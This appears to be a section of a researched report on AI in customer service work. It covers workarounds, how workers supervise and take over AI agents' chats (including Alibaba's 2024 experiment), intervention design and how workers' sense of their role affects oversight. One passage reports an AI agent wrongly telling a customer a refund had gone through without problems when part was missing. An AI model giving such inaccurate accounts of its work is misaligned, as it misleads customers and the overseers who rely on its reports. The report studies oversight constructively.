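Little of the retyping and translating at the power company would appear in a job description. Sociologists call this articulation work. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to Anselm Strauss, who used it in 1985 for fitting together the many separate tasks that make up a larger job. In a service centre, this includes copying a detail from one program to another or keeping a customer talking while a search loads. The term covers more than workarounds, since most articulation work breaks no rule.

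Both are easy to see in *Diagnosing machine problems on the phone*, a study from the 2000s of a copier company's European helpline. O'Neill, Castellani and colleagues watched support staff for three weeks. The staff had a searchable knowledge base without generative AI. Its designers meant them to enter the customer's problem, find the matching case and take the customer through the solutions in order.

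Customers seldom described faults in the terms used in the knowledge base, so staff translated complaints about chewed paper into technical terms and the instructions into ordinary language. They often started searching before the customer had finished talking, then asked standard questions, such as how heavy the paper was. The questions were relevant, but they also gave staff time to find the right page. All of this was articulation work within the intended procedure.

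At other times the staff departed from the procedure. Some read only the list of cases and used it to remind themselves of questions to ask. Others diagnosed the fault themselves, then opened the knowledge base to look up the code they needed for the record. This was a reasonable workaround, but a manager who counted the codes would assume the knowledge base had supplied these solutions and overestimate how much it helped.

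In *Expert systems in (inter)action*, a chapter on diagnosing office machine faults by telephone, Whalen and Vinkhuyzen (2000) criticise the thinking behind expert systems, an older kind of AI built on explicit knowledge. Designers often wanted to put nearly everything needed for a task into the software, so that users would need their own knowledge only to enter data and retrieve answers. But when a customer's first description is incomplete, deciding what to enter already takes much of the skill of diagnosis.

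The same is true of much shorter calls. Muller, Carr and colleagues (*Telephone Operators as Knowledge Workers*, 1995) studied directory assistance at the American phone company U S WEST, where operators looked up numbers in calls that averaged less than half a minute. The researchers filmed ten operators, analysed 50 calls from each and asked the operators to comment on the recordings. In 53% of the calls, the operator did some kind of knowledge work, such as helping customers to work out what they needed. When one customer asked for "Vialsystics", the operator guessed "vital statistics" and asked whether they meant birth records. At a second office, where an observer scored calls live, without recordings, the figure was 41%.

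Other researchers had modelled the work of operators who place and bill calls, and had described it as routine. Muller and colleagues suspected that these models left out the harder part of the job. They watched one such operator handle 128 calls and found knowledge work in 38% of them, but in only 17% of the calls that just needed connecting and billing. One operator on one morning is thin evidence, but it shows how a task can look simple if the analyst selects the simple cases.

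In a later paper, *Invisible Work of Telephone Operators*, Muller (1999) asked how other analysts could have missed what his team found obvious. He concluded that work is invisible because of the analyst's perspective, not because of the work itself. Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argue similarly that people see work only through indicators, such as a finished product. At the power company, the finished product is a completed form, which looks the same whether the assistant transcribed the phone number correctly or a worker typed it in. A manager who sees only forms has no reason to think that the transcription needs repair, or that the repair takes time that a worker on piece rates may not be paid for.

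### Is a workaround a form of oversight?

Some workarounds correct a system's errors, as oversight should. Alter describes engineering analysts, studied by Gasser (1986), who knew from experience that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids. They got the right answers by entering the temperature coefficients as if the pipes would run cold, while someone who followed the instructions would have passed on a wrong result.

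*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 27 workers at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. The interviews took place in 2023, when generative AI tools were much weaker. The tools' drafts often got local institutions or language wrong. Workers rewrote them, replaced the information with local sources, switched to another tool, or gave up on AI for the task. Most of these firms had no official system, so switching tools broke no rule. In a service centre with one approved assistant, the same switch would be a workaround, and it could stop the same errors from reaching customers.

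Abdulhamid and colleagues call the final checking "release work", meaning the work of making sure a document is defensible before a client sees it. They distinguish it from articulation work because one person can do it without coordinating with anyone. The distinction also helps in judging when switching to another tool involves oversight. The worker exercises oversight by noticing that the draft is wrong and holding it back. Switching tools is only a way to replace the draft, and it involves no oversight if the worker switches because the second tool is faster.

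Workarounds can also defeat a check. Alter cites research by Vogelsmeier, Halbesleben and Scott-Cawiezell (2008) at five nursing homes, where the ordering software provided oversight by blocking excessive doses of medicine. Staff got past the block by entering several smaller doses that added up to the full order, instead of raising it with the pharmacist or the doctor. Some of the large doses may have been justified, but the workaround bypassed the review that the block was meant to prompt.

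Hospital nurses likewise attached copies of patients' identification barcodes to carts and doorjambs, according to a study by Koppel and colleagues (2008) that Alter also cites. Scanning these copies does not confirm the identity of the patient in the bed, but the nurses faced real obstacles, including failing batteries and wristbands that patients had chewed.

A call-centre example is less dangerous but probably more typical. Lederman, Shanks and Gibbs (2003), again cited by Alter, describe insurance sales systems that required customer details before showing a price. Workers entered dummy data so they could give callers a quote sooner, which left the company with false records. An AI assistant that later drafted replies from those records would repeat the invented details to customers, and the next worker couldn't tell where they came from.

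A workaround can hide a fault in a system even when it introduces no errors of its own. Lee, Narayan and colleagues report a case at a university, where Lee was building a chat interface to let non-technical staff query spending data through Microsoft Copilot. The records would exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than the model could take in at once. Lee wrote a script that condensed the data into short reports, which Copilot could handle. The script worked, but it was unofficial, and it hid both Copilot's limit and the work needed to get past it. Anyone who saw only the answers might conclude that Copilot could handle the full data. This is Lee's own account of a project that also involved a dispute with managers, so it illustrates how a fault can be hidden but doesn't show how common this is.

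Simply avoiding a system also does not bring workers' complaints to anyone who can change its rules. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. A crew member at a restaurant or retail chain with automated scheduling said that staff followed the system for a while after an inspection and then went back to doing what they wanted. The same worker wondered why one colleague always got the same station, but could not find out. The crew may have had a fair complaint about the schedule, but ignoring it did not bring that complaint to the people who could act on it. Avoidance can also cause problems for others, and a supply chain analyst in the study said that ignoring the system "breaks everything for everyone else".

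On balance, a workaround can involve oversight but is a poor substitute for it. The engineering analysts had the knowledge and time that oversight requires, but apparently not the authority to correct the software. Workers with that authority can usually make corrections openly, which leaves a record that whoever maintains the system can use. Without that record, the fault recurs with the next customer, and the service depends on the next worker knowing the workaround, which a new recruit may not.

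Blocking every workaround would remove the dummy data, but it would also leave workers, like loan consultants, unable to overrule a system they believe is wrong. Lee, Lee and Mutlu propose building "case repair" into the system so that workers can add missing context or adjust a result there. At the power company, this could be as simple as an address field that workers can type in and that logs each change. The log would also provide the figures that Qin and colleagues lacked.

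Organisations must notice a workaround before they can act on it, and they differ in what they do next. Röder and colleagues, in *A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-enabled business processes* (2014), contrast research that treats workarounds as failures of control with research that treats them as a source of improvement. According to *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms*, suitable governance can lead to improvement, either by making a workaround official practice or by leading the organisation to fix the mismatch that caused it.

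Whalen and Bobrow (2011), in *Communal knowledge sharing*, recall that Xerox researchers built an expert system to help field technicians diagnose faults in customers' copiers. When the researchers watched the technicians at work, they found that the system addressed the wrong need. Technicians could already deal with known problems, and wanted help with those for which no standard solution seemed to apply.

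## Supervising an AI agent and taking over its conversations

An AI assistant's output goes to workers first, so they can retype a garbled phone number or rewrite a draft. An AI agent sends its messages straight to the customer, and its supervisor usually learns of a mistake after the customer has read it. The supervisor's job is therefore to notice problems quickly and repair conversations that the agent began.

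### From monitoring to recovery

If an AI agent is talking to the customer in the lamp dispute, the supervising worker monitors the chat, responds to an alarm or notices trouble without one, takes over, and tries to recover the conversation. The worker needs different information on the screen at each stage.

A worker monitoring chats has to choose which one to read, and a full transcript helps only if the worker has time to read it. A one-line summary of each chat, with the customer's request, the agent's last answer and its next step, would be more useful. For the lamp, the summary might include "about to refuse refund under delivery rule". The worker needs that warning because a refusal based on an incomplete reading of the product page looks orderly in the transcript.

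The idea of using an alarm to direct a worker to a particular chat predates today's models. *Time to Transfer* (2020) defined the task of predicting when a chatbot will fail and passing the customer to a person in time. The system in *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024) detected faltering conversations and prompted a remote operator to take over, and the operator then spoke through the software.

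Alibaba used two alarms in August 2024. A technical alarm went off when the customer's request moved beyond what the agent could handle, and an emotional alarm went off when the customer's words showed frustration or doubt. The worker needs to know which alarm went off and what triggered it, because a customer who has started asking about a cracked lamp needs a new answer, while one who has typed "are you even human?" needs to know that a person has joined the conversation.

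Alarms can miss failures that have no outward sign. Wang and colleagues describe a customer who had paid 653 but got back only 598. The agent guessed that the question was about a closed transaction, and later replied that the refund had gone through without any problem. The worker who took over found that a service fee was missing from the refund request and paid back the rest. The customer never scored above 2 on the researchers' five-point scale of negative sentiment, so an alarm based on anger would have had little to detect. A less persistent customer might have accepted the agent's answer.

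A worker who takes over a conversation has to catch up before the customer loses patience. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a handover should contain: the original request word for word, what the agent has done and failed to do, the reason for the escalation, the current state of the task, and next steps that are clearly suggestions. In the lamp case, this would include the customer's claim that the page promised free delivery, the rule the agent quoted, and whether the agent had contacted the seller.

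Commercial products pass on some of this. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant variables, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. The vendors' documentation does not show that any of these products tests whether the worker has understood the case. A summary can also repeat the mistake that made the takeover necessary. For example, if the agent never considered the product page, its summary may describe the customer as disputing a valid charge.

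During recovery, the worker needs to know which actions the agent has completed and what it has promised. Otherwise, the customer may get two refunds or none. The screen must also make clear that the agent has stopped replying. The worker then has to win over a customer who has already explained the problem once.

### Intervening without taking over

Intervenability means designing automated systems so that people can interrupt and adjust them while they run. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, restricts the term to temporary changes, after which the system resumes normal operation. An intervention interface lets people see what the system is doing, offers suitable ways to intervene, and makes each intervention easy to start, end and undo.

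Herrmann distinguishes six levels of intervention by how much planning they require. His examples come from cars, smart homes, warehouses and industrial plants, but the levels also apply to service chats.

| Level | What the person does | Possible use in the lamp dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects a decision and lets the system resume later | Hold the refusal until the seller has replied |
| 2 | Changes the decision in the current case | Replace the refusal with a refund request |
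| 3 | Changes the data or rules for the current case | Tell the agent that the page promised free delivery |
| 4 | Changes a rule to explore its effect on the current case | See what the agent would offer without the order threshold |
| 5 | Changes the rules for certain future cases | Have the agent pass on disputes about this lamp until the seller corrects the page |
| 6 | Changes several connected cases, allowing for side effects | Pause all refusals involving this seller while checking which other chats that delays |

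An emergency stop is cruder than any of these. Herrmann's example is the automatic brake assistant in trucks, which can brake needlessly when a car merges in front. Some drivers switch the assistant off and forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the assistant briefly and restore it automatically.

Intervention also differs from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. Turning the knob on an office coffee machine to get one strong cup is an intervention. If nearly everyone turns it, somebody should change the default. Likewise, if workers keep correcting an AI agent on the same point, somebody should reconfigure it, so Herrmann wants systems to record interventions and let workers note their reasons.

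Alibaba's workers could realistically only take over the whole conversation. A worker who wanted to correct one fact about the lamp also had to handle the rest of the conversation, which gave workers a reason to hesitate when a problem was small or uncertain.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a lighter intervention, in which an AI support agent asks a worker one question and then carries on. In its example, a customer has two active orders but mentions cancelling only one. The agent sends the worker a question with a set of possible answers, and a default applies if the worker doesn't answer in time. This could spare a busy worker from taking over the whole conversation. But if the worker is too busy to answer, the customer gets the default, so the default needs to be safe.

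Intervenability remains a proposal. Herrmann acknowledges that no one has yet systematically designed a complete intervention interface, and he derived the six levels from theory rather than from watching people intervene. Laboratory tests are also difficult because people intervene in response to exceptional problems, which researchers cannot easily anticipate or reproduce.

### What supervision achieved at Alibaba

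The Alibaba experiment tested full takeover on a large scale, using an AI agent the company had developed by May 2024. The company used employee IDs to assign 302 of 647 workers to supervise the agent, while the other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The agent worked from 15 to 31 August, and the first two weeks of August served as a baseline.

The data cover 680,676 chats over both periods, and 39,432 of them (5.8%) were suitable for the agent. Alibaba labelled the suitable chats in both groups, so the researchers could compare the same kind of chat with and without the agent. They compared how workers in each group changed from the baseline.

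In suitable chats, the agent shortened conversations by about 15% and lowered ratings by 0.412 points on the five-point scale, with a margin of error that puts the drop between about 0.19 and 0.64. In the main analysis, which averaged results by day, repeat contact rose by 2.3 percentage points, but the rise was not statistically significant. When the researchers averaged by hour instead, the rise was 2.5 points and was significant. The agent may therefore have left slightly more problems unresolved.

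Wang and colleagues then compared four groups of supervised chats: those taken over after a technical alarm, those taken over after an emotional alarm, those where the worker triggered the takeover, and those nobody took over. They paired each chat with a similar one that a worker in the control group had handled from the start. They matched chats on twelve characteristics, including the type of problem, the worker's past performance, and the emotion and urgency of the customer's first message, as scored by a language model. They found matches for 11,069 of the 11,507 supervised chats.

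Wang and colleagues analysed the logarithm of duration, so a coefficient of *b* corresponds to a proportional change of e^*b* − 1. For chats without a takeover, the coefficient is −0.646, and e^−0.646 is about 0.524, so these chats were 48% shorter. Wang and colleagues read the coefficient directly as a fall of 64.6%. They made the same mistake with the increase after emotional alarms, which was 50% rather than 40.8%.

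| What happened | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact (percentage points) | Rating | Share of total rating loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover after technical alarm | 4,879 | +21% | +0.4 (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) | Under 1% |
| Takeover after emotional alarm | 954 | +50% | +6.0 | −0.928 | 18% |
| Takeover on worker's initiative | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 (weak evidence) | −0.524 | 14% |
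| No takeover | 3,874 | −48% | −0.6 (not significant) | −0.858 | 67% |

Technical takeovers took longer than chats that a worker had handled throughout, but customers rated the two about the same. The margin of error allows for ratings nearly 0.2 points lower after a takeover. For many of these customers, the agent may have done little except delay their contact with a worker.

The last column multiplies each group's share of chats by its fall in ratings. Chats without a takeover made up 35% of the total and their ratings fell by 0.858 points, so they lowered the overall average by 0.35 × 0.858, or about 0.30 points. Emotional alarms account for 0.08 points and worker-initiated takeovers for 0.06, while technical alarms add almost nothing. The sum is about 0.45, close to the 0.412 from the randomised comparison.

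These shares are approximate because customers rated only 17% of the matched chats. They were also more likely to rate chats in the emotional group and its matched comparisons than in the group without a takeover. Weighting the groups by rated chats instead of all chats leaves the total at about 0.45 but lowers the share from chats without a takeover to 62%.

On either calculation, most of the loss came from conversations that no alarm and no worker interrupted, so faster or more skilful takeovers could not have helped these customers. If supervisors had stepped in more often, they would have lost much of the time the agent saved. If customers disliked the agent's manner, as Wang and colleagues suspect, changing how it writes (reconfiguration, in Herrmann's terms) would be more practical than asking workers to take over each chat (intervention).

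### Does earlier takeover work better?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the timing of a takeover matters. Emotional alarms tended to come late in a chat, after frustration had built up. Technical alarms and worker-initiated takeovers came much earlier, and those chats had better results. This comparison does not show that taking over earlier would have improved results, although customers plausibly become harder to satisfy the longer they argue with software.

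Workers were randomly assigned to get the agent, but whether and why a chat ended in a takeover depended on how the conversation went. The emotional group consists of chats in which the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful, and those customers would probably have given lower ratings anyway.

Suppose one customer in ten gets angry no matter who serves them. Angry customers give a rating of 2 and the rest give 4, so the average is 3.8. If an alarm picks out exactly the angry customers and a researcher compares them with a cross-section of control-group chats, the angry customers' ratings will be 1.8 points lower, even though neither the agent nor a late takeover did any harm.

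Matching on the first message reduces this problem only slightly, because many customers begin calmly and get angry later. Chats without a takeover should have better ratings than average, because the group excludes chats in which an algorithm or a worker detected trouble, yet their ratings still fell by 0.858 points.

Worker-initiated takeovers also involve a choice. Workers may have picked the hardest chats, as Wang and colleagues warn, or the ones they thought they could save. They may also have needed spare attention to notice trouble. In the baseline period, workers in this group averaged 2.65 simultaneous chats, compared with 2.96 in the emotional group. The difference is small, but it suggests workers' usual workload may explain part of the apparent benefit of stepping in early.

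The difference in ratings is also uncertain. Ratings fell 0.40 points less after worker-initiated takeovers than after emotional alarms, but a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.5 points either way. The evidence for a difference in repeat contact is stronger. Chance alone would not easily explain the gap of 9.2 percentage points, but differences between the cases could.

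The fall of 0.928 points is relative to chats that a worker handled throughout, not chats left to an agent after the customer got angry. It therefore also doesn't prove that late takeovers fail, since takeover may have prevented an even worse rating. To measure the benefit of timing, Alibaba could randomly vary the alarm's sensitivity and compare all the chats under each setting, including those with no alarm.

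More sensitive alarms have a drawback too, because an alarm that goes off early has to rely on weak signs. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to rate how much each turn in failed conversations contributed to the failure. In customer-support conversations, the models rated only 4.7% of turns as highly relevant, and the first of these came on average 73% of the way through, compared with 84% in appointment-booking conversations.

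Baidya and colleagues built a monitor with an adjustable balance between accuracy and speed. It weighs a reward for a correct prediction against a cost for delay:

α × reward for accuracy − (1 − α) × cost of delay

The higher α is, the longer the monitor waits for better evidence before raising the alarm. At its most accurate setting with a simple alarm threshold, the monitor was right on 81% of the customer-support conversations, compared with 70% for a simpler predictor.

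Even an alarm of roughly that accuracy would produce many unnecessary takeovers. In 1,000 supervised chats, 86 customers would become frustrated if the proportion matched that of the emotional alarms at Alibaba. An early alarm that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest would bring workers into about 69 chats where they were needed and 183 where they weren't. The extra takeovers might not bother those customers, given the normal ratings after technical alarms, but they would burden the workers and the customers in their other chats.

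### Why workers did less after emotional alarms

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results after emotional alarms partly to the effort workers made after taking over. They measured this effort by counting workers' messages and using a language model to score the content. Trained assistants checked 500 chats and agreed with the model's scores on 92% to 95% of them.

| After takeover | Worker-initiated | Technical alarm | Emotional alarm |
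|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply delay | 18.7 seconds | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds |
| Rounds of messages with the worker | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Worker's share of all rounds | 60% | 65% | 43% |
| Messages from the worker | 9.9 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| Seeking information (1 to 3) | 1.60 | 1.57 | 1.47 |
| Providing a solution (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.71 |
| Chats in which the worker was proactive | 56.6% | 57.5% | 44.4% |
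| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.69 | 1.73 | 1.71 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that workers disengaged rather than thinking carefully, because the workers were slower but did not write more. The researchers connect this to learned helplessness, the psychological theory that people stop trying after finding that their efforts make no difference. On this reading, a worker who receives an angry customer late in the conversation sees little chance of success and stops trying.

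The differences are mostly modest. Workers sent about 11% fewer messages after emotional alarms than after technical ones and replied about a second more slowly. The largest difference is in the worker's share of rounds, but this share is a poor measure of effort because it falls when the agent continues for longer before the takeover, even if the worker does just as much.

The averages suggest that this is what happened. If workers' 5.1 rounds after emotional alarms made up 43% of the chat, the whole conversation lasted about 12 rounds, and the agent handled about seven of them. The same calculation for technical alarms gives about three rounds with the agent. Both figures are rough, because dividing two averages does not give the average for individual chats. Emotional alarms therefore came later in absolute terms, but the worker's contribution after them was only slightly smaller.

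The content scores are harder to dismiss, especially the 13-point gap in proactivity between technical and emotional alarms. But the effort figures are group averages that do not adjust for differences in the problems. Payment issues made up 58% of the emotional group and 41% of the technical group, while after-sales issues were nearly twice as common in the technical group. A payment problem may offer less to investigate or fewer solutions to propose.

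Workers may also have had less left to do. After seven rounds with the agent, a customer has probably already supplied the order number and a screenshot, so asking again would annoy them and achieve nothing. In other chats, the customer may have been angry because the rules allowed no refund, which more effort could not change. The scoring is another complication because the researchers told the language model to give low marks when a chat was very short or full of stock replies and showed little evidence of effort.

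Pay is a weaker explanation. Workers were paid by volume, so they had little reason to spend longer on a difficult chat, but they were paid the same way after technical alarms.

Learned helplessness remains a possible explanation, but the experiment did not measure how likely workers thought they were to succeed. Workers who had given up might also have shown less empathy, but empathy hardly differed between the groups. Harder cases and late takeovers could produce much of the pattern without any change in workers' motivation. Asking workers at takeover whether they thought the chat was recoverable would help to separate these explanations.

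### Designing the supervisor's screen

Research on exam grading gives some idea of what supervisors want from an interface. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience. Each participant had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 answers. The participants then discussed what support they needed and designed interfaces on paper.

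Most participants began by grading the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They knew their role was to oversee the system, but one said the familiar layout of the answers had brought back old habits. They found grading this way slow and frustrating, and some felt useless. A service worker who reads every line of an agent's chat could have the same problem, spending nearly as much time as it would take to serve the customer directly.

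Some groups responded by removing controls, against the usual instinct to give supervisors as many as possible. Two left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each test, because having to decide on every answer encouraged people to regrade them all. One group separated finding errors from correcting them. This approach suits grading better than live service, because a grader can correct mistakes later but a customer is waiting for a reply.

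Filters transfer more easily. Participants wanted to sort answers by the AI's confidence, find unusual ones, or concentrate on students just below the pass mark. One wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most". A service worker could begin with chats in which the agent is about to refuse a large refund. Confidence alone would be a risky guide because an agent can be confident and wrong, as in the refund example, where it told the customer there was no problem.

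Faas and colleagues turn these ideas into twelve considerations for designers, covering variety, understanding, feedback, control, relationships and workload. They warn that improving one can harm another. For example, participants liked the idea of discussing decisions with a friendly, human-like AI, but this could make them less critical of it. The workshops show what people asked for after 20 minutes of supervision, but they don't show whether the designs would help people catch more errors.

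A follow-up study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), tested some of the ideas in real work. For three months, eight university tutors reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students, each giving feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive, so the researchers changed the interface for the final weeks. A filter for choosing conversations made the task more stimulating, and a way to share interesting cases gave tutors a sense of community.

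These tutors reviewed finished conversations, whereas Alibaba's supervisors worked in real time. Both approaches are useful to service centres. Live supervisors can help a customer before the chat ends, and later reviewers can look for faults in the many chats that triggered no alarm. Those chats caused most of the fall in ratings at Alibaba, and reviewers could have examined them without having to reply to customers within seconds.

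Later review has its own weakness, because even with the new interface the tutors doubted that their feedback made any difference. Faas and colleagues argue that a better interface cannot solve this when overseers never find out how their interventions affect the system or its users. The tutors had good reason for doubt, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback first, and it changed the assistant only once in the three months.

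## How workers' view of their role affects involvement

A worker can have a clear interface, enough time and the right permissions and still let a mistake pass because they don't see catching it as part of their job. Occupational identity is a worker's understanding of what the job is and what makes someone good at it. It differs from job satisfaction, fear of losing the job and trust in a tool. A contented worker with a permanent contract may regard refund decisions as the company's business, and one who dislikes the job and expects to lose it may still take pride in getting them right.

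Suppose two workers receive the same draft in the lamp dispute, which says the delivery charge stands because the order fell below the threshold for free delivery. Both believe that such drafts are right nine times out of ten and know that opening the product page takes 30 seconds, so checking ten drafts would take five minutes and find one mistake on average. One worker thinks her job is to give customers the company's answer quickly and politely. If the answer is wrong, she blames whoever built the assistant, so she sends the draft without checking. The other thinks his job is to settle disputes and would see a wrong answer as his own failure, so he opens the page. They trust the assistant equally, so a survey question about trust would not show which of them checks its drafts.

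A strong sense of their role does not always make workers better at overseeing AI. A worker who prides himself on warmth might reword every draft to sound kinder but never check it against the product page. He would be heavily involved in the conversation but would still pass the draft's factual errors on to the customer.

### Loan consultants who lost the decision

*What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) provides the most detailed case. It studied the German branches of a large banking group that had handed decisions on loans of up to $100,000 to a system the paper calls CleverLoan. The system, which was not a language model, scored applicants on details such as age, income and place of residence, checked outside credit records, and adjusted its criteria based on which customers repaid.

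An earlier version of the system only made recommendations, which loan consultants could change or ignore. The version launched in 2017 made the decision and set the terms. Consultants typed in the customer's details, waited a few minutes and explained the result using a guideline the system generated. They could not overrule the decision or see how the system reached it.

Strich and colleagues illustrate the change with a customer who wants to borrow $80,000 to renovate his house. Under the old process, his consultant would have noticed his occasional overdrafts and his unpaid loan at another bank, but approved the request anyway because of their long relationship. CleverLoan rejects the request because he has too much debt, and she has to turn him down even if he offers to pay a higher interest rate.

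Drawing on interviews with American workers, Lee and colleagues distinguish arbiters, AI systems that make consequential decisions workers then have to explain, from assistants, which leave the decisions to workers. They call the extent to which workers remain accountable for outcomes the AI now decides the "accountability-authority asymmetry". This asymmetry was severe for loan consultants, who received customers' complaints about decisions they could neither change nor fully explain.

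The researchers conducted 64 interviews during 2019: 39 with consultants, 14 with managers at the bank and 11 with staff of the company that supplied the system. (Strich gives the number of consultants as 60 in the University of Passau's *When artificial intelligence puts the question of meaning to loan consultants*, but the paper's own breakdown lists 39.)

Consultants who had made loan decisions before CleverLoan felt they had lost standing. They had trained for years and had thought of themselves as "problem solvers" or "creative artists". One compared the old job to being a mayor or a pastor, someone people could always go to for advice. Now many felt like data entry assistants. They also shared their job title with people who would not have qualified for it before, because the bank had moved front-desk and reception staff into loan consulting.

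Those newcomers gained what the experienced consultants had lost. They had the same job description and tasks as their senior colleagues, but saw themselves as consultants who accompanied the customer through the process. One said that because the system made the decision, "you can't actually make mistakes", a belief that gives a consultant no reason to look for them.

Strich and colleagues identify seven ways in which consultants protected or strengthened their role. Only one of them could change a loan decision.

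| Strategy | Who used it | What they did | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresighted consulting | Experienced consultants | Used the system's alerts to approach customers early, for instance when one applied for a loan elsewhere | None, though it brought in new applications |
| Enhanced consulting services | Experienced consultants | Moved the conversation from the loan to savings plans and other products | None |
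| Data manipulation | Some experienced consultants | Altered the customer's details | Could turn a refusal into an approval |
| Self-elevation | Experienced consultants | Stressed that they could handle complex questions or an outage and newcomers couldn't | None |
| Responsibility transfer | Newcomers | Showed rejected customers the system's decision to end the discussion | None, and it discouraged objections |
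| Illustration of consultation | Newcomers | Explained the result by following the system's guideline | None |
| Reassurance | Newcomers | Put questions to the supplier's staff by live chat or video | None |

Responsibility transfer is the most worrying of these for oversight. A customer who objects to a refusal may have information the system lacks, such as that an old debt has been paid off. Consultants who welcomed the end of "a long discussion" lost a chance to hear this, but they had little incentive to listen because they could not have changed the decision.

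The chat reassured newcomers, but it also meant that experienced consultants no longer heard their questions. One newcomer liked it because "you don't have to tell your colleagues you didn't know it". The supplier's staff who answered the chat may have given better answers than colleagues would have, but the experienced consultants were best placed to recognise an odd decision.

### Altering the data to change the decision

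CleverLoan tended to reject people who had recently moved to Germany, but it did not verify how long an applicant had lived there. One experienced consultant said that changing the length of residence from one year to two could turn a red decision green. Other consultants tried to work out which details mattered and adjusted them slightly.

The supplier knew about this. Its software looked for entries that consultants changed after a refusal, although some of these changes only corrected typing errors. According to the supplier's former chief executive, the company usually did nothing about a single consultant but responded when it found a cluster of manipulations at one branch.

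One consultant described making a false entry for a customer who seemed nice, and perhaps subconsciously "to get back a certain capability". A false entry could be a workaround for a consultant who knows an applicant is a good risk and sees no other way to correct a bad decision, but this motive has more to do with restoring the consultant's role than with correcting errors. The bank had automated these loans partly because it blamed high default rates on consultants' subjective judgments, and Strich and colleagues report that defaults fell afterwards. Some manipulations may therefore have brought back the kind of mistake the system was meant to prevent. CleverLoan also learned from repayments, so a false entry could have distorted its later decisions.

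LMU's *How AI is changing occupational roles, skills, and career paths* (2025), a later profile of Mayer by her university in Munich, gives a more favourable view of what appears to be the same project. It reports that the manipulation exposed incorrect outputs, which the company then improved with the help of the employees' expertise. The profile does not give the number of errors. The consultants' expertise improved the system only after someone examined what they had done. An official way for them to object could have supplied the same information without false records.

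Mayer and Strich (2024), in *Who am I in the age of AI?*, extended the research to three organisations that had introduced AI for decision-making. They warn that an organisation's strategy for introducing such a system can itself create problems. Mayer argues in the LMU profile that managers underestimate how much AI can change the meaning of a job even when they don't intend to replace anyone.

The bank's system, CleverLoan, was unusual in leaving consultants nothing to adjust. Strich and colleagues contrast this with Nelson and Irwin's (2014) study of librarians, who at first disparaged internet search and later redefined their role around helping people use it. The librarians could do this because they could work with search engines and become good at using them, whereas consultants could develop little skill with CleverLoan beyond working around it.

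AI assistants in service centres leave workers more room to adapt because workers still decide what to send. *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026) found that people who conducted interviews with live AI help accepted the AI as a supporting tool but insisted on making the "final call". They rejected behaviour that made the AI seem like a competitor or an assessor. One participant asked why they were interviewing at all if the AI was better at it. Keeping the final call protected the interviewers' sense of their role, but they did not necessarily use it to catch the AI's mistakes.

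### Emotional labour and customers who suspect a bot

Much of what service workers regard as skill lies in how they treat people. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" in *The Managed Heart* (1983) for managing one's own expression as part of a job. A worker who responds calmly when a customer shouts about an $8 delivery charge is doing emotional labour. The worker may only act calm or try to feel calm, for example by imagining that the customer has had a terrible day.

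Companies were scripting this part of the job long before they had language models. Fortune (2016) quotes a scripted reply to a customer whose cable television has failed. The worker thanks her for being a customer for five years, apologises, claims to be a cable customer who also loves watching films with the family, and only then confirms the reason for the call. The article notes that a customer might reasonably doubt that a human had answered.

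Software can now talk like this too, so customers have more reason to suspect that they are talking to a machine. Landymore's *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI* recounts Bloomberg's 2025 interviews with workers whose callers had mistaken them for AI. One of them, Jessica Lindsey, took calls for American Express at the outsourcing company Concentrix. Callers regularly shouted at her to put them through to a representative. She sometimes coughed or giggled to show that she was human, or asked what she could say to prove it. Callers often yelled at her and hung up, and some of these calls left her in tears.

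Another Concentrix worker, Seth, estimated that customers asked him about once a week whether he was an AI. One questioned him for 20 minutes, including about his hobbies. He partly blamed his employer, which required workers to follow the script exactly or risk losing their jobs. Nell Geiser of the Communications Workers of America union told Bloomberg that such scripting spread in the 1990s, when electronic tools let managers monitor workers closely. Current systems can flag a wrong word or tone of voice.

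These scripts take away the most natural ways to sound human, such as an unplanned joke or a remark about what the customer just said. They can also keep workers from correcting mistakes. If the script gives the wrong delivery rule, a worker who tells the customer the correct one takes a personal risk. The worker may therefore read out the script even while knowing that a good colleague would correct it.

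Several customers had spent time with an automated system before they reached Lindsey, so some of their anger was about that system. The time workers spend proving they are human counts as involvement, but it doesn't help check the information customers got from the software.

AI can also make the work feel less robotic. Armen Kirakosian of the outsourcing company TTEC told the Associated Press, in a story republished by Carrier Management (2025), that AI "has taken [the] robot out of us", because he often has the customer's full profile on the screen before he says hello and can spend more time helping. A photo caption in MarketBeat's *AI shakes up the call center industry* identifies him as a senior manager for training at TTEC, so his experience may differ from that of people who take calls all day. His account is still compatible with Seth's, because software that looks up a customer's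 history leaves the worker more freedom in the conversation than software that enforces a script.

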